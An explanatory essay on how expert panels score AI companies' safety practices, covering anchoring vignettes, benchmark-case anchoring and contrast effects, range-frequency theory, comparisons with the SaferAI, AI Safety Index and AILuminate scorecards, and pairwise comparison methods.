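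In *The European Common Space*, Bakker, Jolly and colleagues used the vignettes as "bridge votes", shared items that link the national scales. LSE's *Mapping Europe's party systems* (2015) presents the result for 14 countries. Germany's Free Democrats are among the most right-wing parties, and Sweden's Left Party is among the most left-wing. Experts were least certain about the economic position of parties that care more about other issues, such as the British National Party.

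So correction sometimes changes the scores very little, and a panel can't know whether it will without trying it. Economic left and right may be an unusually easy case, though, because political scientists have used the terms for so long. *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions* (2022) describes the socio-cultural scale as more complex, since different issues form its core in different countries. "Governance" at an AI company is probably more like the socio-cultural scale, because one expert may think mainly of whistleblowers and another of who can stop a release.

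### A panel of seven

Unlike V-Dem, a panel of seven experts doesn't need bridge coders if all seven score all nine companies. A severe expert lowers every company's average by the same amount, so the order of the companies stays the same.

An expert who spreads scores widely can still have too much influence. Suppose six experts give one company a 6 and another a 5, while a seventh gives them a 2 and an 8. Both companies average 5.4, so the seventh expert has cancelled out the other six experts' preference for the first company. If the seventh also gives the vignettes a 1 and a 9, while the others give them a 4 and a 7, the version of the correction that keeps distances puts the first company ahead, 0.59 to 0.41. But if an expert gives the vignettes a 4 and a 5, this version turns that expert's 8 for a company into a 4.0, far above the other experts' corrected scores, so the five-value rule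 is safer for a small panel.

Vignettes are more useful when experts don't all score the same things, as on the AI Safety Index. They can also help explain why one expert's scores are low. If Adeyemi gives low scores to both the real companies and the vignettes, she uses the scale differently or has a higher standard. If she gives low scores only to the real companies, she may know something about them that the other experts don't, and the organisers should ask her before they correct any scores.

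The organisers could ask new reviewers of AI companies to grade some of the evidence from the previous edition, so that their scores overlap with those of earlier reviewers. V-Dem similarly asks its new experts to score 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well as recent years. Since it began doing so, their scores for recent years have been closer to those of long-serving colleagues.

Such a panel is too small for the rest of V-Dem's model. Seven experts who score nine companies on one criterion produce 63 scores. On a five-level scale, each expert has four thresholds, so the model would have to estimate 28 thresholds, a typical error for each expert and a position for each company, or 44 numbers in all. On a scale from 0 to 10, it would have to estimate 70 thresholds alone, which is more than the number of scores. The model could still produce estimates, but they would depend heavily on the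 statisticians' assumptions.

Estimating each expert's reliability would be especially risky. Nobody can observe a company's true position, so the estimates would depend largely on how well each expert agrees with the others. Moreau, who was alone in counting internal use as release, could be rated unreliable and given less weight for that reason. One such mistake hardly matters among a few thousand experts, but on a panel of seven it could discount the scores of the only person who noticed a real problem.

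A small panel can only roughly estimate how severe each expert is overall. If an expert's score for any one case is typically off by a point, the average of two vignette scores is off by about 1/√2, or 0.7 of a point. If the experts' real differences in severity are smaller than that, subtracting the severity estimate from each expert's scores could add more error than it removes. Using four vignettes would reduce the error to half a point. Using nine real companies that every expert has scored would reduce it to about a third of a point, but only if the expert doesn't have a lower opinion of the whole industry than the others do.

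Writing enough vignettes would also be a lot of work. Three vignettes for each of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators would make 111. Three for each of its six domains would make only 18, but each would have to describe several practices at once. The 2009 guide warns against this because experts who weigh those practices differently would interpret the same vignette differently. A panel could reasonably start with the two or three criteria on which its experts' scores differ most.

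V-Dem also publishes its experts' individual scores without their names, so other researchers can try a different correction. If a panel of only seven experts did the same, readers might guess who gave which score. The panel could at least publish each company's average before and after the correction, along with the vignettes, so readers can see how far the correction changed the result.

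## How does a benchmark case shift the scores of everything judged after it?

Judging one thing often affects how people judge the next, even though practice cases and vignettes are meant to show how experts use a scale without changing what they think of the real companies. V-Dem's historians, who knew a less democratic century best, scored the years after 1900 higher than other experts did. A benchmark case could shift a panel's scores in a similar way, and comparing the panellists with one another wouldn't reveal the shift, because they have all seen the same case.

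Psychologists call a shift towards the reference *assimilation* and a shift away from it *contrast*. After reading about an excellent company, a panel might score real companies higher than it otherwise would have (assimilation) or lower (contrast).

### Weights near and far

*Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (Sherif, Taub and Hovland, 1958) reports an experiment that produced both effects. Six students lifted hidden weights of 55 to 141 grams by pulling a handle, and rated each from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). In the first session they had no reference weight, and they used the six ratings about equally often. In nine later sessions they lifted a reference weight before each weight they rated, and the experimenters told them to call the reference a 6. The reference weighed 141 grams in one of these sessions, the same as the heaviest weight they rated,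 and more in the others, up to 347 grams.

With the 141-gram reference, the students' ratings of the ordinary weights moved up towards 6. With the more distant references, the ratings moved down and clustered at the low end of the scale. Six students is a small sample, but each gave 3,000 ratings and all showed the pattern.

Two smaller experiments, with four and three people, used references at or below the lightest weight. Ratings again moved towards a near reference and away from a distant one, but only a narrow range counted as near. With ordinary weights of 75 to 141 grams, ratings moved towards a reference of 71 grams but away from much lighter ones. Sherif and colleagues expected this range to be wider when the weights are more varied, so whether a reference counts as distant depends on the weights people compare it with.

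Students who showed contrast by lowering their ratings were arguably following the instruction, because if 347 grams is a 6, then 141 grams is proportionally about a 2.4. The assimilation is harder to justify. The 141-gram weight already belonged at the top of the scale, so calling it a 6 gave the students no reason to rate lighter weights higher.

*Modifying the Meaning of the Upper Anchor Predictably Shapes Ratings* (Okhamafe, Silverman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of redefining the top of a scale. Twenty-six people with experience of strength training pushed or pulled at 20% to 100% of their maximum force and rated the effort from 0 to 10. In one session, a 10 meant the greatest possible effort in the same exercise. In another, it meant the greatest effort they had ever experienced or could imagine, and people thought of things like lifting a car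 or climbing a steep mountain.

Ratings for pressing down with one foot were about 32% higher under the first definition than under the second. So an effort that people would have called a 10 became about a 7.6 when they compared it with lifting a car. A third definition set the 10 at the hardest pull people could make on a fixed bar. The ratio between foot and knee exercise ratings was nearly the same whether a 10 meant this pull or the hardest effort imaginable, because the new definition had shrunk both ratings by a similar proportion. Weber's and Adeyemi's different ideas of a 10 had the same effect on their scores.

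### Adding an ideal company to the list

Bless and Schwarz (2010) distinguish theories in which context changes the standard that people compare something with from theories in which it changes their picture of the thing itself. The psychologist Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory*, which dates from the 1960s, belongs to the first group. According to Parducci, people rating a set of things compromise between two habits. They place each thing by how far it lies between the worst and the best in the set, and they also try to use all parts of the scale about equally often, which makes a thing's place in the ranking matter too. In a formula:

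judgement = *w* × position in the range + (1 − *w*) × position in the ranking

Both positions go from 0 for the worst thing in the set to 1 for the best. The weight *w*, also between 0 and 1, is how much the range counts.

Suppose a rater judges four companies whose true quality is 10, 15, 20 and 35, and gives both habits equal weight, so *w* is 0.5. The company at 20 is (20 − 10)/(35 − 10) = 0.40 of the way along the range. It scores higher than two of the three other companies, so its position in the ranking is 0.67. The rater's judgement of it is the average of the two, 0.53.

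Now the organisers add an invented company with a quality of 100. This makes the range much longer, so the company at 20 is only (20 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 0.11 of the way along it. It still beats two companies, but there are now four others, so its position in the ranking is 0.50. Its judgement falls to 0.31, although its quality is still 20.

| True quality | Judgement among the four | Judgement with the ideal case |
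|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 35 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 100 | – | 1.00 |

The gap between the companies at 20 and 35 also shrinks, from 0.47 to 0.21. How much it shrinks depends on *w*. For a rater who looked only at the range, the gap would fall from 0.60 to 0.17, and for a rater who looked only at the ranking, it would fall from 0.33 to 0.25. The order of the companies stays the same in every case, but a rater who has to round to one of a few scores might give both companies the same score.

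The theory explains contrast but not assimilation. Even if the invented company had a quality of 36, just above the best real one, the judgement of the company with a quality of 20 would fall from 0.53 to 0.44. The students' ratings rose with the 141-gram reference, but nothing in the formula would produce such a rise. Bless and Schwarz likewise say that theories about the standard specify when contrast is likely.

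People can adapt to a new range quickly. *Mona Lisa is always happy* reports an experiment in which people judged whether variants of the portrait looked happy or sad. Judgements differed between two conditions, and the difference was already visible in the first five of thirty rounds. The researchers concluded that if people had adjusted their idea of "happy" to the variants in front of them, they must have done so almost at once. A panel's scores might also shift after only brief exposure to an ideal company.

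### When the reference is only a number

A number can also shift judgements when it isn't attached to a weight, face or company. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this famous with a 1974 experiment, which *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* (Bornmann and Ganser, 2025) describes. People watched a wheel of fortune produce a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in a group that got a 10 and 45 in a group that got a 65. Psychologists call this an *anchoring effect*, which is unrelated to anchored scales despite the similar name.

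Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was *insufficient adjustment*. People start from the number and move away from it only until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Suppose a panellist would find any score from 4 to 6 plausible for a company. She would stop at 6 if she started from an 8, and at 4 if she started from a 2.

The main rival explanation is that a number changes which evidence comes to mind. *Anchoring Revisited* gives the example of people asked whether the average temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C. To answer, they consider whether it could be 20°C and think of facts that would fit, perhaps warm summer days. Those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate, so it comes out too high. Similarly, a panellist asked whether a company deserves more or less than an 8 might think first of its outside tests and respected researchers.

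This theory, known as *selective accessibility*, also allows for contrast, in which judgements move away from the reference. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, found contrast when the first question was about something different enough from the subject of the second. The facts people had in mind then didn't apply to the new subject, and may have served as a comparison instead.

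A third theory is that the number distorts the scale. After people have thought about 800 metres, 300 metres seems small, so they need a larger number to express how tall they think the Eiffel Tower is. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested this on 512 people. They first compared 13 objects and distances, one after another, with random numbers from 1 to 1,000 metres, then estimated all 13. Twelve other questions in metres separated each comparison from its estimate. If each number had only distorted the scale, the questions in between should have replaced its distortion with their own.

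The original number still had a strong effect, with estimates for the same object about 234 metres higher after the highest random number than after the lowest. The number from the previous comparison had no clear effect. Scale distortion is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although people could have formed an estimate during the comparison and remembered it. Bahník accepts that the theory works better when one estimate influences the next, as when people give lower estimates for the Eiffel Tower after estimating the height of Notre-Dame.

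The other two theories, selective accessibility and insufficient adjustment, are both in doubt. Harris and colleagues (2019), cited in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reported failures to replicate a key result behind selective accessibility. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction from the number. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found a pattern that fits insufficient adjustment better than selective accessibility. Several processes may contribute to anchoring, and how much each contributes probably varies with the task.

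### How large is the effect, and are experts immune?

Numerical anchoring has replicated well, unlike many famous results in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including anchoring.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results on anchoring, in which a number people see first draws their later estimates toward it. The average effect was 0.825 standard deviations, which is large, and it stayed large after a correction for journals' preference for positive findings. The effect was smaller, and sometimes absent, when the number was random, when people just happened to see it, or when it measured something else, such as a weight before an estimate of length. The organisers chose the benchmark case's score deliberately, and it is on the same scale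 as the scores that follow, so none of these exceptions applies to it.

The best evidence on experts scoring quality comes from Bornmann and Ganser, who surveyed 12,041 researchers. Each researcher rated a paper they had cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some first had to say whether the paper's quality was higher or lower than their access code for the questionnaire, a random number from 1 to 99. A code 10 points higher raised the rating by about 1 point, or by 0.7 if the researchers knew the code's purpose. In an earlier study by the same group, researchers only typed in the code and it had no effect, so the comparison is a likely cause of the shift.

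Ratings therefore moved by about 10% of the change in the random number, compared with 36% (20 points out of 55) in the wheel of fortune experiment and 23% in Bahník's. The researchers may have been harder to influence because they were rating papers they had used, but knowing a paper better didn't reduce the effect within the survey. In the *Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, though, people who felt they knew more about a subject were less susceptible. Less than 3% of the researchers invited to the survey answered. Because a random process assigned the codes, this matters more for how widely the result applies than for whether the codes had an effect.

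Experience doesn't make people immune either. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, 2004) describes trial judges with more than 15 years' experience on average whose sentences still shifted with the sentence someone had demanded. In a real court, such a demand may reflect how serious the case is, so a judge who considers it isn't necessarily being irrational.

*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024), a careful experiment with experts, found no anchoring. In it, 108 computer science researchers reviewed an invented paper. Some saw an animated figure frozen on an early frame, which made the paper's method look almost useless. After these reviewers had scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores.

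The study tested whether reviewers would stay too close to their own first scores. Before the correction, when a random reviewer who had seen the full figure from the start was paired with a random reviewer who had seen the frozen figure, the first gave the paper's evaluation a higher score in 64% of pairs, with ties split evenly. After the correction, this fell to 49%, so the two groups' scores were about the same. A study of this size could have missed a small effect, particularly since the frozen figure had lowered the overall scores only a little. Still, the result suggests that experts can abandon a score when they are shown a specific fact they had wrong. Osei did the same with Larkfield after reading the note about the removed section.

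The *Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that more extreme numbers pulled judgments toward them more strongly, whereas in the weights experiment, the distant references were the ones that pushed ratings away. A benchmark case combines a company with a number, so it can have both effects. If a panel learns that an ideal company scores 10, the number may pull the scores of real companies up while the comparison with the ideal company pushes them down.

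This might explain why Sherif and colleagues found both effects. Their reference always had the label 6, so any pull from the number would have been roughly constant, while the contrast grew with the reference's weight. The pull would then be stronger than the contrast only when the reference was close to the other weights. This is only a guess, since no session tested the label without the weight.

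### A changed opinion or only a changed number

When a panellist's score moves after a benchmark case, either their opinion of the company or their standard for a 10 has changed. In the earlier formula, 10 × *q*/*T*, *q* represents the opinion and *T* the standard. If an ideal case convinces Weber to raise *T* from 50 to 100, his score drops from 6 to 3, though his opinion of the company is unchanged. If the case instead reminds him of a weakness he had overlooked and he lowers *q* from 30 to 25, his score drops to 5 because he thinks worse of the company.

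The effort ratings are the clearest example of people using the numbers differently, because they produced nearly the same forces in each session and the ratio between exercises hardly changed. Range-frequency theory describes the same kind of change. In that theory, the set of companies affects the rater's judgement of each company but not what the rater knows about it. The contrast in the weights experiment is harder to classify, because a weight may really feel lighter after a much heavier one. The students gave only ratings from 1 to 6, so nobody can tell whether the weights felt different or the students just used the numbers differently.

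Selective accessibility changes raters' opinions by bringing different facts to mind. The examples on the form in the lecture experiment probably changed opinions too, because they seem to have affected what raters remembered. Bahník's result also fits people changing what they believed about each object better than it fits them changing what they meant by a metre.

Insufficient adjustment falls between a change of opinion and a change in how someone uses the scale. When people estimate the height of a tower, a different number means they believe the tower has a different height. But a score from 0 to 10 has no unit, so a panellist who hesitates between 4 and 6 may hold the same opinion whichever she writes down. Bornmann and Ganser leave open whether their access codes changed what researchers thought of the papers or only how they used the scale. Both can happen at once. *Perceptual anchoring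 effects* (2023), a study of how people judge proportions by eye, reports both a bias in people's responses and a change in how sensitive their estimates were to what they saw.

To help separate the two, organisers could show the ideal case to half of the panel, then ask everyone to score the same real company and list which requirements it meets. If the half that saw the case gave lower scores but listed the same requirements, the case changed only how they used the numbers. If their lists differed too, the case changed what they noticed or believed, or how they read the requirements.

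Written levels fix what each number means, so they should limit changes in how raters use the numbers more than changes in their opinions of a company. On the scale for outside testing, a company that meets only the requirements for level 2 gets a 2, whether or not the panel has just read about a perfect company. *T* no longer depends on the best company the rater can think of. But if a suggested score of 3 makes a panellist forget a restriction on what the testers could publish, she will sincerely conclude that the company meets level 3.

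The protection also depends on the wording. If level 3 requires "deep access", a rater who has just read about testers with complete access for a year may take "deep" to mean more than she did before. Some evidence also suggests that limiting the scale does little by itself to reduce anchoring. A meta-analysis of legal decisions, which Palo Alto University summarises in *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, found that anchoring was no weaker on scales with fixed ends than on open-ended ones. But fixed ends still leave each person to decide what the numbers mean.

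## What goes wrong when no real company resembles the benchmark case?

A benchmark case helps raters only if they can compare real companies with it. Larkfield was easy to compare because, like many developers, it had an outside tester, a safety framework and a few gaps in its safety practices. Comparison is harder if organisers describe an ideal company, combine strengths that never occur together, or pick a real company that soon changes its policies. Even with a well-chosen case, raters may mistake its score for a pass mark.

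### A case far above every company

The organisers might describe a developer that manages risk as well as a nuclear operator and tell the panel that it scores 10. SaferAI sets a similar standard, but with a list of practices instead of a described company. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark". If a panel expressed the twelve frameworks' results as whole numbers from 0 to 10, two companies would get a 3, seven a 2 and three a 1. On a five-level scale from 0 to 4, three companies would get a 0 and the other nine a 1, including both OpenAI and xAI, even though OpenAI's 33% is about twice xAI's 16%.

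SaferAI averages scores across 65 criteria, so small differences add up to different totals, but scores on a single criterion can still bunch near zero. Eight of the twelve companies get 0% for a commitment to look for previously unknown risks, and the other four get 10%. A lower standard wouldn't always separate the companies. All twelve get 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, because none of them makes that promise.

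The AI Safety Index gave six of its nine companies an F for existential safety, including Meta and Mistral, even though its reviewers noticed a difference between those two. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers welcomed Meta's first engagement with extreme risks, while its recommendations fault Mistral's leadership for playing such risks down and sometimes dismissing them.

Correcting the scores with vignettes can crowd all the companies onto one score, since the five-value rule gives a 1 to every company rated below the weaker vignette. The version that keeps distances does better because it preserves the companies' order. With vignettes at 6 and 9 out of 10, Anthropic's 3.4 becomes −0.87 and Cohere's 0.8 becomes −1.73. But this version works only if a one-point difference means the same to raters between 0 and 3 as it does between 6 and 9, where both vignettes are.

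Stelling and colleagues have a good reason for their high standard. Regulators, investors and civil society may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries, and a standard based on what AI companies do today couldn't measure how far they fall short of that. They add that aviation and nuclear power improved gradually by learning from accidents. AI companies may not get that chance if a single accident could do irreversible harm.

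This defence works for a scorecard meant to show the gap, but less well for one meant to compare companies or encourage them. Microsoft and Amazon both have 18%. If one of them raised its score by half, to 27%, most readers would still see a failure.

### The peer ceiling

SaferAI's second point of comparison is 51%, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues treat this as a sign that higher scores are feasible, since a typical company could almost triple its score by adopting commitments that others have already published.

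But the peer ceiling also describes a company that doesn't exist. It combines G42's risk committee, OpenAI's advisory group, Microsoft's internal audit and NVIDIA's safety drills, and nobody has shown that one company could run all of them together. A company that wanted to copy both Naver and Anthropic would first have to decide who makes the final decisions about risk. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes them. Under the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer do.

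Some practices in the benchmark case may have been promised but not carried out. For 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as the frontier has the top score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. Taking the best of twelve scores also tends to select scores that are too high by mistake. If all twelve companies deserved 25% on a criterion and a rater mistakenly gave one of them 50%, the ceiling for that criterion would be 50%.

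The ceiling also varies a great deal between dimensions:

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Median as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 27% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 39% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 61% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% | 35% |

Relative to the ceiling, the typical company scores highest on risk analysis, where even the combined best practices score lowest. OpenAI's 28% there equals the ceiling, to the nearest percentage point. The problem with risk analysis is that no company has set a better example, but a reader who saw only the last column might conclude that companies should work on governance and leave risk analysis alone.

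A benchmark based on peer companies also shifts when those companies change. If the leading company on a criterion weakens its commitment, the top of the scale drops and the other companies move closer to it without improving. According to GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues point out that under such rules, a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the others. They also cite a concern of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. That may be a fair concern for a company, but an outside panel has no competitors and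 can keep its standard fixed.

Publishing both yardsticks, as SaferAI does, seems better than publishing only one. The full criteria describe what the public might reasonably expect, and the ceiling shows how much of that some company has done or at least promised.

### One case and three grounds for comparison

A benchmark case can also be at the right level on the scale and still be no use, because no real company has a similar mix of strengths. For example, the organisers might give a score of 5 to an invented developer called Ashcombe. Ashcombe keeps its models on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, and a board committee can stop a release. It has a detailed safety framework that no law requires, but it publishes hardly any research and tells outsiders little about its models.

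Lindqvist, Osei and Moreau agree on all of this. But when they compare other companies with Ashcombe, Lindqvist thinks about whether a company can still intervene after a release, Osei about who can stop one, and Moreau about how much outsiders can learn. They then score three other invented companies:

| Company | Lindqvist | Osei | Moreau | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes its model weights | 1 | 5 | 8 | 4.7 |
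| Strong research, weak governance | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Chinese developer that relies on regulation | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5.0 |

On the scorecard, the three companies look about as good as one another and as Ashcombe, but none of the experts believes they are. Statistical correction wouldn't reveal the problem, because no expert scores especially harshly.

Real panels have to deal with all three types. Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so its customers decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. The company told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises this approach. The objection has some merit, because one of the index's indicators measures whether a company stops people from disabling a model's safety mechanisms through further training, and a company can hardly do that after releasing the weights. But openness doesn't explain Mistral's last place. An open-weight developer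 can still publish a safety framework, as Meta has done and Mistral has not.

Google DeepMind is a good example of strong research with weak governance. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it credit for its record of safety research and its support for outside researchers. SaferAI gave it 11% for risk governance, and only Magic and Cohere scored lower. Raters will put DeepMind well above a 5 if they compare it with Ashcombe on research, and well below if they compare it on governance.

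The institute gives its reviewers a short guide to China's national laws, local rules and technical standards so that they don't judge Chinese companies by assumptions from the United States and Europe, where voluntary policies and public documents matter more. The reviewers still have to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. The institute concludes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership, and it criticises complete deference to the government as a strategy for existential safety. Someone else could argue that a rule the state enforces is worth more than a promise a company can withdraw. All of Ashcombe's policies are voluntary, so comparing these companies with it wouldn't settle the argument. The panel has to settle it in the level descriptions before anyone scores.

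### When the benchmark company changes

Using a real company saves the organisers from inventing one, and every expert already knows something about it. Suppose a panel had scored Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a 6 in autumn 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that, according to the Future of Life Institute, commits the company only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

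If the panel keeps treating Anthropic as a 6, Anthropic's score can't fall, however much its policy weakens. The other companies' scores rise instead. Suppose a rater rated the quality of Anthropic's old policy at 40 and rates the new one at 32. A company whose policy the rater rates at 20 used to get 6 × 20/40 = 3. It now gets 6 × 20/32 = 3.75, even though its policy hasn't changed.

The panel would probably split, because some experts would be thinking of the new policy and others of the one they remembered. Even naming the company doesn't identify a single document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so SaferAI had to choose which document to score. It chose the older policy because it was more comprehensive.

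Choosing another company as the benchmark would hardly have been safer, because other companies' frameworks have changed too. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that oversee its safety decisions, while the third refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The second also gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and the third omits this figure. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many of its commitments. Stelling and colleagues had to work out the effect of these changes themselves, because neither company clearly justified them. They give Anthropic credit for explaining its own change at length. Such an explanation helps a panel decide whether the benchmark company deserves a new score, though someone still has to do the scoring.

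### When a score looks like a pass mark

Larkfield's 2 for outside testing reflects which requirements it met, not whether meeting them is good enough. But Weber might assume that the organisers chose a company in the middle of the scale because it was acceptable. He might then give a 1 to a company that met the same requirements if he thought its models were too dangerous to release. Adeyemi, who applies the level descriptions as written, would give that company a 2, so the benchmark case would have caused the kind of disagreement it was meant to prevent.

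Readers can make the same mistake with the AI Safety Index. Its best grade is a C+, which would be a pass in many university courses, but the institute says even the strongest companies are far from meeting adequate safety expectations.

Scores for AI models can have a similar problem to scores for companies. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium for testing AI systems, runs a test called AILuminate, which grades chatbots by comparing them with a reference. As of June 2026, the newest version with public grades is Safety v1.0. MLCommons sends each chatbot 12,000 unpublished prompts about twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. It then uses a group of other AI models to judge which answers violate its rules.

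As MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains, the reference combines the results of two small models with published weights, the best performers with fewer than 15 billion parameters (a common measure of a model's size). If the reference violates the rules in 2% of its answers, the grades work out like this:

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | If the reference is at 2% |
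|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | Over 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many | Under 1% |
| Excellent | Fixed at less than 0.1% of answers | Under 0.1% |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as the best small open models. MLCommons warns that a good result shows only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of an earlier version of the test had found many problems that could give people a false sense of safety. Of the five grades, only "Excellent" has a fixed standard, and even that allows almost one bad answer in a thousand. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many people ask and what they ask about.

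References that don't resemble the thing being graded cause less trouble for MLCommons than for a panel of experts, because MLCommons gives every model the same prompts and counts violations the same way for large and small models. Nobody can count governance in this way. But even with violations, equal counts don't always mean the same thing. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with images in which some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request.

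A reference made from models can also go out of date. If a new version of the test used a reference that violated the rules in 1% of its answers, a chatbot that violated them in 2% would fall from Good to Fair even though the chatbot itself hadn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues explain that, to address this, MLCommons requires companies to state the version of the test when they publish results. Once MLCommons retires a version, companies have to declare results from that version obsolete and unfit for decisions about safety.

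### Designing better cases

The simplest remedy for crowding is to use several cases that cover the range real companies fall in. With three vignettes worth 10%, 20% and 30% on SaferAI's scale, there are seven possible positions, and the twelve frameworks would occupy six of them. Cohere would be below the weakest vignette, Anthropic and OpenAI above the strongest, and the others spread between those extremes. The organisers would first need a trial round to find the range. They could still include an ideal company to show readers the gap, but should introduce it only after the experts have scored the real ones. Adding a distant case beforehand would push the real scores together, as range-frequency theory predicts.

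Solving Ashcombe's problem requires a separate case for each criterion. If the experts see only a description of a board committee when they score governance, they can't compare companies on research instead. The organisers could use real passages, such as Meta's threat scenarios for risk modelling, without naming the company. Writing a case for each of SaferAI's 65 criteria would be too much work, but one or two for each of its four dimensions might be manageable. But practices depend on one another. Thorough testing is worth little if nobody has the power to act on the results, and a rater who judges testing alone won't take that into account. A panel that cares about this should ask for an overall judgement as well.

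If the organisers want to use a real company as the benchmark, they should describe it as it was on a fixed date. The benchmark would then be "Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 of May 2025" instead of "Anthropic", and the dossier would stay the same whatever Anthropic did next. Experts would score Anthropic's current policy like any other company's. They may find it hard to forget what happened after that date, so changing the company's name and any identifying details would help.

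A frozen case eventually becomes too old to be useful, for example when it describes tests that nobody runs any more. Before dropping it, the organisers can have one panel score both it and its replacement. If the old case still gets a 6 and the new one gets a 5, they know roughly how scores from the two periods relate.

Experts should also be able to say that none of the cases is comparable with a company. Otherwise, an expert who sees no resemblance between Ashcombe and an open-weight developer has to choose a feature to compare them on, and other experts may choose a different one. The organisers should ask anyone who uses this option for a reason and a score based on the level descriptions alone, so that experts don't use it to skip difficult companies. If four of seven experts choose it for the same company, the panel needs another case.

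To measure how far a case shifts the scores, organisers can randomly assign different cases to different raters. A panel of seven is too small for this to work well. Suppose experts' average scores typically differ by one point because some experts are more severe than others. With three experts in one group and four in the other, the difference between the groups' averages would typically be off by √(1/3 + 1/4), or about 0.76 of a point, from severity alone, so a half-point shift would be impossible to detect. With thirty people in each group, the error would be about 0.26, so organisers could test their cases on sixty graduate students or policy analysts before showing them to the panel. This assumes that experts would react to a case much as the test group did, which may not be true.

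### Comparing companies in pairs

A panel can also do without a benchmark case and ask its experts which of two companies manages its risks better. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how to turn such choices into a scale in 1927. Most people now use a simpler formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each company a strength, *s*, and assumes that the probability of an expert preferring company A to company B is

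*s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, an expert prefers A to B with a probability of 3/4. In practice, a computer starts with the experts' choices and finds the strengths that best fit them.

Comparing companies in pairs removes the effect of each expert's severity, because nobody gives a number. Weber and Adeyemi disagreed about what a 10 means, but they would make the same choice for every pair. It also doesn't matter how far the real companies are from an ideal one.

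The choices can also show when experts are comparing different things. Suppose five of seven experts prefer A to B, and six of seven prefer B to C. The formula then rates A as 2.5 times as strong as B, and B as 6 times as strong as C, so A should be 15 times as strong as C. That gives each expert a 15/16 probability of preferring A to C, so we would expect six or seven of the seven to do so. If only four do, the companies don't fit well on a single scale. Perhaps some experts are thinking of research when they compare A with B and of governance when they compare A with C. The organisers should then have the experts compare the companies separately on each criterion.

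Much of the evidence for the method comes from schools, where judges read two essays and choose the better one. *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined 49 such assessments and found that each piece of work needed 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Nine companies make 36 pairs, and each company appears in eight of them. If all seven experts judged every pair, each company would have 56 comparisons, well above the 26 to 37 needed for 0.90.

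That calculation may be too optimistic, because an essay takes a few minutes to read and a company's file may take a day. An expert who has to remember nine files may fall back on a general impression of each company, and if all seven experts share an impression, their choices will be consistent whether or not it is right. Some software used in the school research also saves time by giving judges pairs that seem close in quality. Tom Bramley of the exam board Cambridge Assessment showed in simulations in 2015 that this can produce a high reliability figure even if the judges choose at random. A panel with only nine companies can avoid this problem by judging every pair.

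The formula also fails when the experts are unanimous. If all seven prefer Anthropic to every other company, the formula has no best estimate of Anthropic's strength, because a higher value always fits their choices slightly better. Statisticians usually handle this by adding a fraction of a win to both sides of each comparison. The size of Anthropic's lead then depends partly on that fraction, so the panel should express more confidence in the order of the companies than in the distances between them.

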